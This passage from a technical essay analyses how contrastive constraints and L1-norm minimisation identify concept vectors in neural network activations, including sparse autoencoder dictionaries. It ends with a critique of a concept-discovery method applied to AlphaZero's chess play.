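The way examples are paired also affects how much the constraints shrink the set. To test their method on individual chess pieces, Schut and colleagues took 100 positions that contained a piece and created 100 counterparts by removing it. Their constraints required every position with the piece to score at least as high as every position without it, not just its own counterpart. The additional comparisons can limit how much "material", the total value of a player's pieces, is mixed into a vector for "bishop". Removing a bishop also removes its value, about three pawns, so any positive mixture of bishop and material satisfies the comparison between a position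 and its own counterpart. But if a position with a bishop and 20 points of material has to score at least as high as one with no bishop and 30 points, the bishop count rises by 1 while material falls by 10, so the weight on material can be at most 1/10 of the weight on bishop.

### How much of the space remains

Constraints eliminate irrelevant directions quickly. Suppose each difference vector is random, independent of the others, and as likely to point one way as the opposite way. A fixed direction v then has a one-half chance of satisfying each constraint and a 2^(−N) chance of satisfying all N. With 100 constraints, the chance of satisfying all of them is about 8 × 10^(−31).

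A concept correlated with the target takes many more pairs to rule out. If formality rises in 90% of pairs and falls in the rest, the pure formality vector has a 35% chance of passing 10 pairs and about a 0.003% chance of passing 100. If formality rises in every pair, the vector always passes. Mixtures that are mostly French are even harder to rule out.

Even when the cone covers a tiny fraction of all directions, it normally has the same dimension as the whole space. If v scores every pair above zero, we can change any of its entries slightly, in either direction, and all the scores will remain positive. In a layer with 16,384 neurons, the vector can therefore still vary in 16,384 independent ways.

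Some of these alterations can be as large as we like. The chess-piece test has 100 × 100 = 10,000 constraints, but they all come from differences between the same 200 activation vectors, and those differences span at most 199 dimensions. The examples don't restrict v in the other 16,185 or more dimensions, because adding a component perpendicular to all the differences leaves every comparison unchanged.

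Fewer constraints are needed if we consider only vectors that are nearly sparse. Plan and Vershynin take vectors of length 1 whose L1 norm is at most √s, which include all those with up to s non-zero entries. They cut this set with hyperplanes placed uniformly at random through the origin. In n dimensions, a number of hyperplanes proportional to s·log(2n/s) is enough, with high probability, to ensure that any two vectors in the set that lie on the same side of every hyperplane are close together. This number grows slowly with n. For s = 10, doubling n from 16,384 to 32,768 raises s·log(2n/s) only from about 81 to 88.

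The theorem leaves the constant of proportionality unspecified, so a researcher can't use it to calculate how many pairs are needed. The bound grows with the fifth power of the precision, so halving the permitted distance multiplies it by 32. More importantly, hyperplanes in uniformly random positions eventually separate any two different vectors, but pairs of real inputs may not if the concepts are correlated or can only be present or absent.

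### When random pairs can be satisfied

A set of constraints may also leave only the zero vector. If this were likely for meaningless pairs, finding a nonzero vector that satisfies all the constraints would be good evidence that the pairs share a concept. Wendel's theorem gives the probability that meaningless pairs leave only the zero vector.

Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, state the theorem under two conditions. Reversing any of the difference vectors must leave their joint distribution unchanged, and any d of them must be linearly independent, where d is the dimension of the space. The probability that some v scores all N difference vectors above zero is then

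[C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)] / 2^(N−1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For five pairs in three dimensions, this is (1 + 4 + 6)/16 = 11/16, or about 69%.

We can check this by counting regions. Each difference vector has a boundary plane through the origin, and these planes divide the space into cones. All the vectors in one cone give the same pattern of positive and negative scores. *A new approach to weak convergence of random cones and polytopes* (2020) uses the fact that a given number of random planes almost always creates the same number of cones. One plane creates 2 cones. When we add a plane to k existing ones, they cross it along k lines, which divide it into 2k sectors, and each sector splits an existing cone in two. The total therefore goes from 2 to 4, 8, 14 and 22 as we go from one plane to five.

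Five scores could have 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, and 22 of these occur. Because each difference vector is as likely as its reverse, the all-positive pattern is among the 22 with probability 22/32 = 11/16. This agrees with the earlier figure for a fixed direction, because the average cone takes up 1/22 of all directions and 22/32 × 1/22 = 1/32 = 2^(−5).

When there are no more generic pairs than dimensions, the probability that some vector v meets every constraint is 1, whatever the pairs have in common. Their difference vectors Δ are linearly independent, so we can solve v·Δ = 1 for all of them at once.

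As randomly labelled pairs are added, the probability that some vector ranks them all correctly falls slowly at first and then abruptly. For N pairs in d dimensions, *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) expresses it as the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which is exactly one half when N = 2d. In 16,384 dimensions, the probability is still almost 1 for 32,000 pairs but almost 0 for 33,500. A researcher who chose the positive example in each of 32,000 pairs at random would therefore still almost certainly find a vector that ranks every pair "correctly".

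Real activations may occupy fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. Schut and colleagues found that 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions in the main layer they searched. In a space of that size, the theorem puts the halfway point at 16,538 random pairs, still far more than a typical set of examples. Wendel's formula doesn't apply to the 10,000 comparisons in the chess-piece test, because they are not independent. But a vector can separate 200 generic points into any two groups once there are at least 199 dimensions, so some vector would satisfy those constraints even if the labels were random.

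Success on the training pairs is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents anything. New pairs are a better test, because a vector that fits random labels should rank only about half of them correctly. A mixed vector can still pass if the confounding concept increases in the new pairs too. Good results on new pairs also don't imply that the solution set is small. For chess pieces, Schut and colleagues often came close to their best accuracy on held-out positions with only 10 data points. Even if each data point was a pair of positions, 10 of them would constrain the vector in at most 19 dimensions.

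### Requiring no response at all

If researchers can identify a confounding concept and estimate its direction, they can require the vector to be orthogonal to that direction. For formality, this means v·d₂ = 0. In the two-neuron layer, only multiples of (1, −0.75) satisfy this equation, and a single French–English pair then determines the sign. Without this constraint, requiring French texts to score higher than English ones leaves a range of vectors that mix French with formality, as long as French increases in every pair.

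Each independent equality removes one dimension from the solution set. In a layer of 16,384 neurons, 100 such equalities leave 16,284 dimensions, but none of the remaining vectors responds to any of the 100 concepts.

Pairs can also express an equality. If two texts are equally French but differ in formality, neither should score higher than the other, so v must satisfy both v·Δ ≥ 0 and v·(−Δ) ≥ 0, which means v·Δ = 0. A softer version limits v·Δ to a small range, such as −0.1 to 0.1. The set of possible vectors then keeps its full dimension, but v can respond to formality only slightly compared with the margin on the French–English pairs.

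An equality removes only the concept it specifies, whereas a pair in which the target rises and another concept falls can limit that other concept even if nobody has thought of it. Equalities also depend on accurate directions, because if the estimate of d₂ contains some French, the equality will distort the French vector as well.

Superposition makes equality constraints riskier. When humour is added to the two-neuron layer, only the zero vector satisfies the equality constraints for both formality and humour. But ranking constraints may still leave a cone of usable, though imperfect, vectors.

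### Version spaces and the choice of pairs

The vectors that satisfy every contrastive constraint form what machine learning calls a version space, in which each rule is a way of ranking pairs. Tom Mitchell introduced the term in the 1970s for the set of all rules that agree with the examples seen so far. This set shrinks as examples arrive.

Tong and Koller (2001), in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification*, used version spaces to decide which examples a person should label. Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces*, describe the principle of choosing the example that divides the version space as evenly as possible, so that either answer eliminates about half of the candidates. Computing the volumes of the two parts exactly is intractable in high dimensions, so Tong and Koller used approximations. One was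 to find the separator with the widest margin around the labelled examples, then pick the unlabelled example closest to it.

A researcher can use the same idea to find informative contrastive pairs. After fitting a vector, they can look for pairs whose correct order is clear but which the vector misranks or scores almost equally. For example, u₁ + 0.5 × u₂ gives the French note and the legal notice with formality 2 the same score. If a notice with formality 3 replaces that one, the vector misranks the pair, and the new constraint lowers the cap from 1/2 to 1/3.

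Active learning has a different aim, though, which is to find a rule that labels examples accurately after few questions. A mixed vector may provide such a rule. If every French text in the collection is formal and every English text is casual, a vector that mixes French and formality labels them all correctly, and no question about those texts can reveal that the vector is mixed.

Even when a revealing example exists, finding it may require checking the whole collection. Gonen and colleagues describe Dasgupta's example of points spaced evenly around a circle on a sphere, where a half-space can separate any one point from the rest. A learner may have to ask for the label of every point to tell whether all the labels are negative or exactly one is positive. A researcher who suspects a particular confounding concept can avoid this search by constructing a revealing pair, such as a casual note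 in French and a legal notice in English.

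## Choosing the sparsest vector that satisfies the constraints

Even well-chosen pairs usually leave many possible vectors, including mixtures of the target with a confounding concept. Schut and colleagues choose among them by minimising the L1 norm:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to the contrastive constraints.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and take "unit" to mean that it contains no irrelevant information. A neuron with a weight of zero can't affect the score, so a vector with few non-zero weights excludes most of what the layer encodes. Whether the excluded information is irrelevant to the concept depends on the pairs and on how the network arranges concepts across its neurons.

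Minimising the number of non-zero entries would be more direct, but *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) notes that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The L1 norm is the closest convex substitute because, when all entries lie between −1 and 1, it is the largest convex function that never exceeds this number. Convexity matters because any local minimum of a convex problem is also a global one.

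### Ruling out the zero vector

If the constraints are v·Δ ≥ 0, the program always returns the zero vector, because it satisfies them all and is the only vector with an L1 norm of 0. Schut and colleagues print equations of this form, but their actual vectors can't have been zero, because they misranked some held-out examples. The zero vector gives every example the same score, so it never violates v·Δ ≥ 0. Their calculation must have included another condition or stopped short of the exact minimum.

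A margin of v·Δ ≥ 1 prevents this, and so does Plan and Vershynin's requirement that the scores average 1, with none below 0. Fixing the length of v at 1 is an alternative, but the vectors of length 1 don't form a convex set, and the resulting problem appears to be intractable.

With either condition, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve. Write each weight as the difference of two non-negative numbers, vⱼ = pⱼ − qⱼ. The problem with a margin is then

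minimise the sum of all pⱼ + qⱼ, subject to (p − q)·Δ ≥ 1 for every pair, with all pⱼ and qⱼ ≥ 0.

At the minimum, pⱼ and qⱼ are never both positive, because subtracting the same amount from both would lower the sum without changing vⱼ. Their sum is therefore |vⱼ|.

### Why few pairs give a sparse vector

If the constraints from m pairs have a solution, they have an optimal one with at most m non-zero entries. Suppose an optimal v has more than m. Some non-zero change w to those entries leaves all m scores the same, because this imposes only m equations on more than m unknowns. Moving v along w in either direction keeps every constraint satisfied. It also keeps the L1 norm the same as long as no entry changes sign, because a rise in one direction would mean a fall in the other, and v is already optimal. We can therefore keep moving until an entry reaches zero, and repeat until at most m non-zero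 entries are left.

The number of independent difference vectors limits how many neurons an optimal vector needs. In the chess-piece test, the differences span at most 199 dimensions, so the program has an optimal vector that uses at most 199 of the 16,384 neurons. Random labels for the 200 positions would give the same bound. A sparse result from a small set of examples is therefore not evidence that the network represents the concept sparsely.

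Adding more pairs can make the chosen vector less sparse. With the single difference vector (1, −0.9), the optimum is (1, 0), but adding a second, (−0.9, 1), changes the optimum to (10, 10).

### When the sparsest vector is the wrong one

For a single pair, the program puts all the weight on the neuron whose output differs most between the two inputs. A unit of weight on any neuron adds the same amount to the quantity being minimized, but it raises the score most on that one.

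Suppose neuron 1 encodes the target concept, neuron 2 encodes a confounding concept, and a pair has Δ = (1, 2). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) both satisfy v·Δ ≥ 1, but (0, 0.5) has the smaller L1 norm, 0.5 rather than 1. The optimum is therefore (0, 0.5), which is sparse but responds only to the confounding concept.

We now add a pair in which the target rises by 1 and the confounder falls by 1, so Δ = (1, −1). The vector (0, 0.5) scores −0.5 on this pair, so it no longer qualifies. The new constraint, v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1, means the L1 norm must be at least 1. The only vector with norm 1 that satisfies both constraints is (1, 0), so the optimum now uses only the target instead of only the confounder.

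In this case, minimising the L1 norm removes the confounder completely, even though the pairs are not balanced. The two constraints alone would not have done so. For instance, the vector (2, 0.9) satisfies both but contains almost half as much of the confounder as of the target. The difference in means, (1, 0.5), also contains the confounder.

More generally, suppose neuron 1 encodes the target and rises by 1 in every pair. The vector (1, 0, 0, …) is then optimal exactly when some weighted average of the difference vectors has no entry larger than 1 in absolute value. This condition is sufficient because any v that meets the margin on every pair must also score at least 1 on the average. If no entry of the average exceeds 1 in absolute value, that score requires an L1 norm of at least 1, which (1, 0, 0, …) achieves. With equal weights, the two pairs above average to (1, 0.5), which meets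 the condition. The first pair alone fails it because its difference vector has an entry of 2. A confounding concept can therefore be more common on one side, as long as it changes no more than the target does on some weighted average of the pairs.

This relies on the target rising by the same amount in every pair. If the first pair is (0.5, 2) instead of (1, 2), the vector with the smallest L1 norm that reaches the margin on both pairs is (1.2, 0.2), which includes some of the confounder to compensate for the weak target. Plan and Vershynin's condition on the average score gives (1.33, 0) for the same pairs, which is the target alone. But their condition does worse on the pairs (1, 2) and (0.1, −0.1), where it gives an equal mixture, (0.67, 0.67), while (10, 0) is one of the optimal vectors under the margin condition. Researchers should therefore report which condition they used.

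The optimum also depends on the scale of each neuron's output. If we divide the second neuron's output by 4, the pair (1, 2) becomes (1, 0.5), and the optimum switches from the confounder to the target. The layer still contains the same information, but a neuron with large outputs needs only a small weight, so the L1 norm penalises it less.

### Recovering a sparse vector from random comparisons

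Minimising the L1 norm provably finds the right vector in one-bit compressed sensing, the problem of recovering a sparse vector v from the signs of its dot products with known vectors Δ. If we negate each Δ whose dot product with v is negative, every observation becomes a contrastive constraint, v·Δ ≥ 0.

Plan and Vershynin minimise the L1 norm subject to these constraints and an average score of 1. They assume that the entries of the known vectors are independent and normally distributed. If x has at most s non-zero entries out of n, this method recovers its direction with high probability, to any fixed accuracy, from on the order of s·log²(n/s) comparisons. For s = 10 and n = 16,384, that is about 550 times an unspecified constant. The same set of random vectors works for every x this sparse.

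The proof combines the earlier result, that two nearly sparse vectors must be close together if they agree on enough random comparisons, with a proof that the program's solution is itself nearly sparse. The solution can be somewhat less sparse than x, which accounts for the extra logarithm. Recovering x from exact dot products takes about s·log(n/s) of them, so recovering it from only their signs requires surprisingly few more.

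Difference vectors from a real network violate the theorem's assumptions in several ways, the most important of which involves confounding concepts. The theorem assumes normally distributed vectors, and the component of such a vector along x is independent of the components perpendicular to it. Reversing the vector to make its score positive therefore leaves each perpendicular component as likely to be negative as positive. This means that only the target concept rises systematically from the second member of a pair to the first, so the theorem does not cover the confounding that makes contrastive vectors polysemantic.

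Under this assumption, the average of the difference vectors also points towards x, so a difference in means would find it with enough pairs. The L1 program needs fewer. With 550 pairs in 16,384 dimensions, the random error in the average would be about seven times as long as the part that points along x. Averaging would need many times more pairs than the layer has neurons, while the number of pairs the theorem requires grows mainly with the number of non-zero entries in x.

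Real comparisons also aren't independent when they reuse the same inputs, and they may never vary in some directions. For example, AlphaZero's activations spanned only about half the dimensions of the main layer. If concepts are either present or absent, even unlimited comparisons may not distinguish a pure vector from a mixture, as in Plan and Vershynin's example with entries of 1 and −1. In that case, the program would return the pure vector because it has a lower L1 norm, even if the mixture were correct.

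Finally, the theorem requires x to be sparse or nearly sparse in the coordinates the program uses. For a concept vector in a neural network, these coordinates are usually the neurons.

### Sparse in which coordinates?

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network represents the target concept along (1, 1) and a confounding concept along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so (0.5, 0.5) is a single-concept vector. It gives the target a score of 1 and the confounder a score of 0.

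In an ideal pair, only the target changes, so Δ = (1, 1). The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give this pair a score of 1 and have an L1 norm of 1, so they are equally good solutions and the choice between them depends on the software. Requiring the fewest non-zero entries leaves only the first two. The vector (1, 0) gives the target and the confounder the same score, while (0, 1) gives them scores with opposite signs. The preference for sparsity introduced this mixing, since the pair contained no confounding and the difference in means, (1, 1), would have been correct up to scale.

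Adding more pairs can correct this. Suppose we add two pairs in which the target rises by 1, while the confounder rises by 0.5 in the first and falls by 0.5 in the second. Their difference vectors are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). The first rules out (0, 1) and the second rules out (1, 0), so the correct vector, (0.5, 0.5), becomes the only optimum even though it is less sparse than the two it replaces.

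The ranking constraints don't depend on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the activations and the vector together leaves every score the same. Rotation can change the L1 norm, however. In 16,384 dimensions, the L1 norm of a vector of length 1 ranges from 1, when it lies along a single neuron, to 128, when it uses all the neurons equally. Minimising the L1 norm therefore assumes that the concept involves few neurons. Schut and colleagues use activations taken after a ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, so this assumption is more reasonable than it would be for arbitrary coordinates. But the network may still spread a concept over many neurons.

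### Sparsity in a learned dictionary

Sparsity could instead be measured over concepts rather than neurons. If we had a dictionary of the directions along which the network writes its concepts, we could minimise the sum of |v·dⱼ| over all the directions dⱼ. This criterion comes close to the definition of a single-concept vector. In the last example, with both directions scaled to length 1, the vector (1, 0) has responses of 0.71 and 0.71, for a total of 1.41. The single-concept vector (0.5, 0.5) has responses of 0.71 and 0, so the new criterion selects it.

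*One-Bit Compressive Sensing of Dictionary-Sparse Signals* (Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory of random comparisons to this case. The vector can have many non-zero entries, as long as its dot products with the N directions in a known dictionary are nearly sparse. A number of comparisons proportional to s·log(eN/s) is then enough to determine its direction, where s measures how many of the dot products are large. The comparisons must still be normally distributed, and the dictionary must meet a technical condition on how evenly its directions cover the space. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the number of comparisons by 128.

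The theorem assumes that the dictionary is known, but nobody has a list of the concepts in a language model or in AlphaZero. Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder to obtain one, so we need to know when the entries it learns match the network's concepts.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that concept directions are identifiable under certain conditions. They treat each activation vector as a sum of a small, fixed number of concept directions with non-negative strengths. They also assume that concepts are reasonably strong when present, that their directions are nearly perpendicular, and that any two concepts rarely occur together. Any other decomposition that meets these conditions gives approximately the same directions, or splits some of them into finer ones.

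Chen and colleagues also proved that a particular training method finds the directions if the directions are also random, concepts occur about equally often, and the autoencoder is large enough. Each concept then has at least one dictionary entry that points almost exactly along it. They believe this is the first such guarantee for training a sparse autoencoder. The proof requires far more entries than seem necessary in practice. For 256 concepts, with three equally strong ones in each activation, its formula gives roughly 256 million entries if each entry is active on 1% of inputs. In simulations with these numbers, 2,048 entries were enough. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the proof treating entries as if they trained independently. In practice, once one entry has learned a concept, the others are less likely to learn it.

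The condition on co-occurrence is a more serious limitation. With n concepts, among inputs that contain one concept, the share that also contain another must be well below 1/√n. For 256 concepts, this threshold is about 6%, and in the simulations the proportion of concepts recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached it. For 10,000 concepts, the threshold is 1%. Probably far more than 1% of texts that mention Christmas also mention December, so the guarantee doesn't cover a dictionary of that size that includes both, even though related concepts like these most need separating.

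Autoencoder training can also be unstable. Chen and colleagues compared three training methods on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A common method that keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries for each input produced the dictionaries that differed most between runs with different random starting values. A concept vector that is sparse in one such dictionary may not be sparse in another.

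### Errors in the codes

A researcher can replace each activation with its code, the list of strengths that the autoencoder assigns to the dictionary directions, instead of measuring how v responds to those directions. The L1 program then runs on differences between codes. This requires accurate strengths as well as accurate directions.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that sparse autoencoders often fail to recover the true strengths of concepts. The theory covers autoencoders trained only to minimise reconstruction error. In one example, three concepts share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. Strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce the activation (0.5, 0.2), because the last two concepts nearly cancel. Even with an optimal dictionary, the autoencoder recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it misses the third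 concept and makes the second, which is the strongest, look weaker than the first.

This can corrupt a perfect contrastive pair. Suppose the second concept is the target and rises from 0 to 1, while the first and third stay at 0.5 and 0.8. The code changes from (0.5, 0, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the difference is (0, 0.2, −0.8). The target appears to rise slightly, and the third concept, which hasn't changed, appears to fall a lot. The L1 program would put all its weight on the third entry, with a negative sign.

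Cui and colleagues prove that, as concepts become extremely rare, the optimal autoencoder recovers their strengths exactly, because almost every activation then contains at most one concept and no other concept can cancel it. They also propose giving less weight in training to dimensions that mix more concepts, which improved the recovered concepts in their experiments. But this reweighting can't distinguish between combinations of concepts that produce the same activation. For example, the activation would still be (0.5, 0.2) if the second concept had strength 0.2 and the third were absent.

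### When the best dictionary divides or mixes concepts

A dictionary also depends on the objective used to train it. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet when training minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the codes. Under these conditions, no entry is active only when another entry is active, so the dictionary can't contain both a broad concept and a special case of it as separate entries that add together.

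The sparsity penalty can favor an entry that combines two concepts. Base64 is a way of writing data as ordinary characters, and smaller autoencoders often have an entry for it. Suppose the network represents "base64" and "contains digits" along perpendicular directions of length 1, and that digits occur only in base64 text. With one entry for each concept, a base64 text with digits has a code of (1, 1) and a penalty of 2. If the "digits" entry instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can represent the same text alone, equally accurately, with a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41. The original "base64" entry is then active only for base64 text without digits.

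No single entry in this dictionary detects base64 in general. If the pairs included only text without digits, the L1 program would select the original entry and miss every base64 text that has digits. With pairs of both kinds, it would have to use both entries. The number of non-zero weights therefore depends on how finely the dictionary divides the concept, and Dorrell shows that wider dictionaries keep dividing concepts further. In the limit, activations share an entry only if they differ only in scale.

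The opposite problem occurs in a dictionary with too few entries, as *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* proves in a simplified model. The concepts have perpendicular directions and are either present or absent, and each dictionary entry represents one concept or the sum of several. For example, a dictionary might have two entries for the three concepts Christmas, December and football. Of the texts, 10% could mention both Christmas and December, 2% only Christmas, 2% only December, 10% only football, and the rest none of them. Each concept the dictionary wrongly omits or adds counts as an error of 1.

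| Dictionary entries | Average error per text |
|---|---|
| Christmas; December | 0.10 |
| Christmas; football | 0.12 |
| December; football | 0.12 |
| Christmas + December; football | 0.04 |

The mixed dictionary has the lowest error because it is wrong only for the 4% of texts that mention Christmas or December but not both. In general, replacing a "December" entry with a "Christmas + December" entry reduces the error if December occurs with Christmas more often than without it. A better optimiser would find the mixed dictionary more reliably, so the mixing here is not a failure of training. In one of the paper's small training runs, an autoencoder's entries each represented almost one concept at the start and became mixed as its error fell.

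A larger dictionary would have room for all three concepts, but the limit on active entries would still favour mixing concepts, because one joint entry can represent a text about Christmas in December that would otherwise need two. The paper proves that if the best autoencoder for a given number of active entries is polysemantic, any autoencoder with only single-concept entries needs more active entries to match its accuracy. These exact results depend on the simplified model. The directions of real concepts are not perpendicular, and their strengths can take more than two values.

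For contrastive constraints, a dictionary that mixes concepts can be worse than the neurons it replaces. Suppose the target is Christmas and a pair ranks a text that mentions only Christmas above one that mentions only December, which is ideal for separating the two concepts. If the dictionary has a joint entry for Christmas and December, both texts activate it equally, so their codes are the same, the difference Δ is zero, and no weights v can satisfy v·Δ ≥ 1. The original activations still distinguish the texts and can satisfy the constraint. If the constraint were v·Δ ≥ 0, a difference of zero would satisfy it automatically, and the researcher wouldn't notice the problem. One alternative is to learn the dictionary from difference vectors instead of single activations, as sparse shift autoencoders do. Concepts that usually occur together can then still receive separate entries if they change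 separately in the pairs.

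## Finding chess concepts in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues had no dictionary of AlphaZero's concepts, so they applied the constraints and the L1 norm directly to its neurons. They had good reason to expect concepts there, because McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had predicted many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although the system had never seen a human game. But Schut and colleagues were looking for concepts that humans lack, which nobody can label examples of, so they took their pairs from AlphaZero's own choices between moves.

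### Constraints from labelled positions

The preprint uses labelled positions only to check that the method finds concepts people already know. These are static concepts, such as "White has a bishop", which can be recognised from a single position. The preprint uses ordinary contrastive constraints, which rank positions with the concept at least as high as positions without it.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the version published in PNAS, gives a different example constraint: v·z ≥ 0 for every position that contains the concept. This barely restricts v. The activations come after a ReLU, so no entry of z is negative, and any v without negative weights satisfies the constraint whatever the positions show. The counterexamples in the preprint's version tie the vector to a concept.

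### Constraints from the search tree

AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a tree search. The network estimates who is winning and which moves are promising. The search explores those moves and the replies to them, recording how often it visited each move and how highly the network rated the resulting positions. The chosen line is the sequence of moves the search selects. An inferior line is a path that did worse on either statistic.

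Schut and colleagues give three possible reasons why AlphaZero prefers one line to another. The chosen line may increase a concept, such as the activity of the player's pieces, or avoid increasing one, such as the loss of a piece. The choice may also be arbitrary because both lines are about equally good. To exclude arbitrary choices, they ignored inferior lines that were too close to the chosen one, with thresholds of 0.20 for the difference in value and 10% for visits.

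If the chosen line increases a concept, its positions should score at least as high as those in the inferior line at every depth, where each move by either side adds one to the depth:

v·z₁⁺ ≥ v·z₁⁻, v·z₂⁺ ≥ v·z₂⁻, …, v·z_T⁺ ≥ v·z_T⁻

Here z₁⁺ is the activation vector after the first move of the chosen line, and z₁⁻ is the activation vector after the first move of the inferior line. T is the last depth compared, which was 5 or 10. For a concept that concerns only the player choosing the plan, the comparison used every second depth. Each candidate concept had its own optimisation problem, built from the lines of one search.

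The method reverses the inequalities for plans that avoid a concept c. This changes the interpretation of a candidate vector but adds no information, because if v satisfies the original constraints, −v satisfies the reversed ones and has the same L1 norm. The best vector for "this plan pursues c" is therefore the negative of the best vector for "this plan avoids c". AlphaZero's preference for one line over another can't show whether it was pursuing piece safety or avoiding piece loss.

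### Inferior lines that branch at different depths

Comparing one inferior line with the chosen line to depth 5 gives only five constraints, in a layer with 16,384 dimensions. Schut and colleagues added inferior lines that leave the chosen line at different points, such as the first, second or third move. They expected the extra constraints to shrink the solution set and make the vector less noisy and less likely to be polysemantic.

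The deepest branching point was T − 5, so that every inferior line was long enough to compare. With T = 10, lines can branch at depths 0 to 5. An inferior line contains the same positions as the chosen line up to the branch, so only later depths add constraints. A line that branches at depth 0 adds 10 constraints, a line that branches at depth 1 adds 9, and so on down to 5, for a total of 45.

With T = 5, the deepest branching point is 0, which leaves one inferior line, departing at the first move. The PNAS article's illustration is slightly inconsistent with this rule, because it shows branches at depths 0, 1 and 2 but gives the maximum depth as 3, as if that number counted the lines. If it did, T = 5 would allow no inferior lines and hence no constraints. The preprint's test on strategic themes used T = 5 with one inferior line per position, which fits reading the maximum depth as the deepest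 branching point. The step intended to prevent polysemantic vectors therefore has no effect at T = 5.

Even 45 constraints are few for a layer of this size, so some vector will normally satisfy them all even if the lines have nothing in common. With the additional lines, the vector may also need as many as 45 neurons instead of 10, so it may well be less sparse.

### When an additional line helps

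Whether another inferior line makes a mixture less likely depends on what happens in it. Suppose a plan makes the player's pieces more active and also wins a pawn. If it has 1 more activity and 1 more material than the first inferior line, vectors for activity, material or any positive mixture of the two pass. AlphaZero may also have rejected a line that wins a second pawn but leaves the pieces passive. The plan has 1 more activity and 1 less material than that line, so the new constraint rules out pure material and any mixture that gives material more weight than activity. Strong players often turn down pawns to keep their pieces active, so such lines are probably common in AlphaZero's search.

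However, an additional line can also rule out the single-concept vectors. Take a plan that gains space on the player's first move, at depth 1, and recaptures a piece on the second, at depth 3. One inferior line departs at the start and does neither. Another departs just before the recapture, so it has the extra space but not the piece. Write the vector as a × space + b × recapture, and require a margin of 1 on each comparison:

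| Comparison | Difference in space | Difference in recapture | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line, depth 1 | 1 | 0 | a ≥ 1 |
| First line, depth 3 | 1 | 1 | a + b ≥ 1 |
| Second line, depth 3 | 0 | 1 | b ≥ 1 |

With only the first line, the pure space vector (a = 1, b = 0) is acceptable. Adding the second line rules it out and leaves only vectors that respond to both space and recapture. If no margin is required, both pure vectors are acceptable, but so is every positive mixture of them. A smaller solution set therefore lowers the risk of finding a mixed vector only if one concept explains the whole plan.

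Branches at odd depths pose another problem because they start on the opponent's turn. If "inferior" means worse for the side making the move, as it normally does in this kind of search, these lines contain a mistake by the opponent. The player may then get more active pieces than in the chosen line, where the opponent defends well. A constraint that ranks the chosen line higher would penalise a vector for representing activity, even if activity was the point of the plan. With T = 10, three of the six branching points, at depths 1, 3 and 5, fall on the opponent's turn. Taking constraints only from every second depth doesn't solve this, because it changes which positions are compared but not who made the mistake.

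### The zero vector

Neither the preprint nor the main PNAS article states a margin or normalisation that would exclude the zero vector. The preprint names cvxpy, a general-purpose optimisation package, as the software, but this doesn't show whether the zero vector was excluded. Numerical solvers stop within a small tolerance of the minimum, so they can return tiny weights instead of exact zeros. If the vectors arose this way, their directions would partly depend on how the solver approached zero.

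The omission matters because the choice of condition can affect the resulting vector. Outside researchers can't rerun the calculation to find out which condition was used, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

### Tests on known concepts

In the supervised tests, Schut and colleagues measured the fraction of constraints the vectors satisfied on positions not used to fit them. In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main trunk, the average was 0.99 for the presence of pieces and 0.92 for strategic themes. It was 0.76 for concepts from Stockfish, a conventional engine whose evaluation function has named components such as "space".

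The Stockfish average includes some concepts that scored 0.0. This is stranger than a poor score, because a random vector should rank about half of the held-out examples correctly. A vector that scores 0 must either rank nearly all of them the wrong way round or give both sides equal scores, as a zero vector would, in a test that counts ties as failures. The intermediate scores for other concepts show that their vectors weren't zero, but the vectors for the concepts that scored 0.0 may have been.

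The labels may also be part of the problem. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which computed 93 Stockfish concepts for another chess network, notes that many are zero when the relevant pieces are absent. For example, a measure of bishop placement is zero in every position without bishops. A dataset may therefore contain few positions where the concept's value differs, although this alone wouldn't produce a score of 0.

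A vector that mixes concepts can also score well on held-out positions. These scores are even less informative about mixing because about 10 examples were often enough. If accuracy hardly changes when most of the constraints are missing, it can't be used to tell how the other constraints affect mixing.

The researchers also amplified concepts by steering AlphaZero with the vectors. Steering can show that a vector influences the choice of moves, but not that it represents a single concept, because a vector that mixes two useful concepts could also influence that choice.

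None of the supervised tests covered the step meant to reduce polysemanticity. The tests on pieces and Stockfish concepts used single positions, and the test on strategic themes used only one inferior line.

### Choosing where to search

To search for concepts without labels, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart in playing strength. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions preferred different moves, because the difference might come from something the stronger version had learned late in training.

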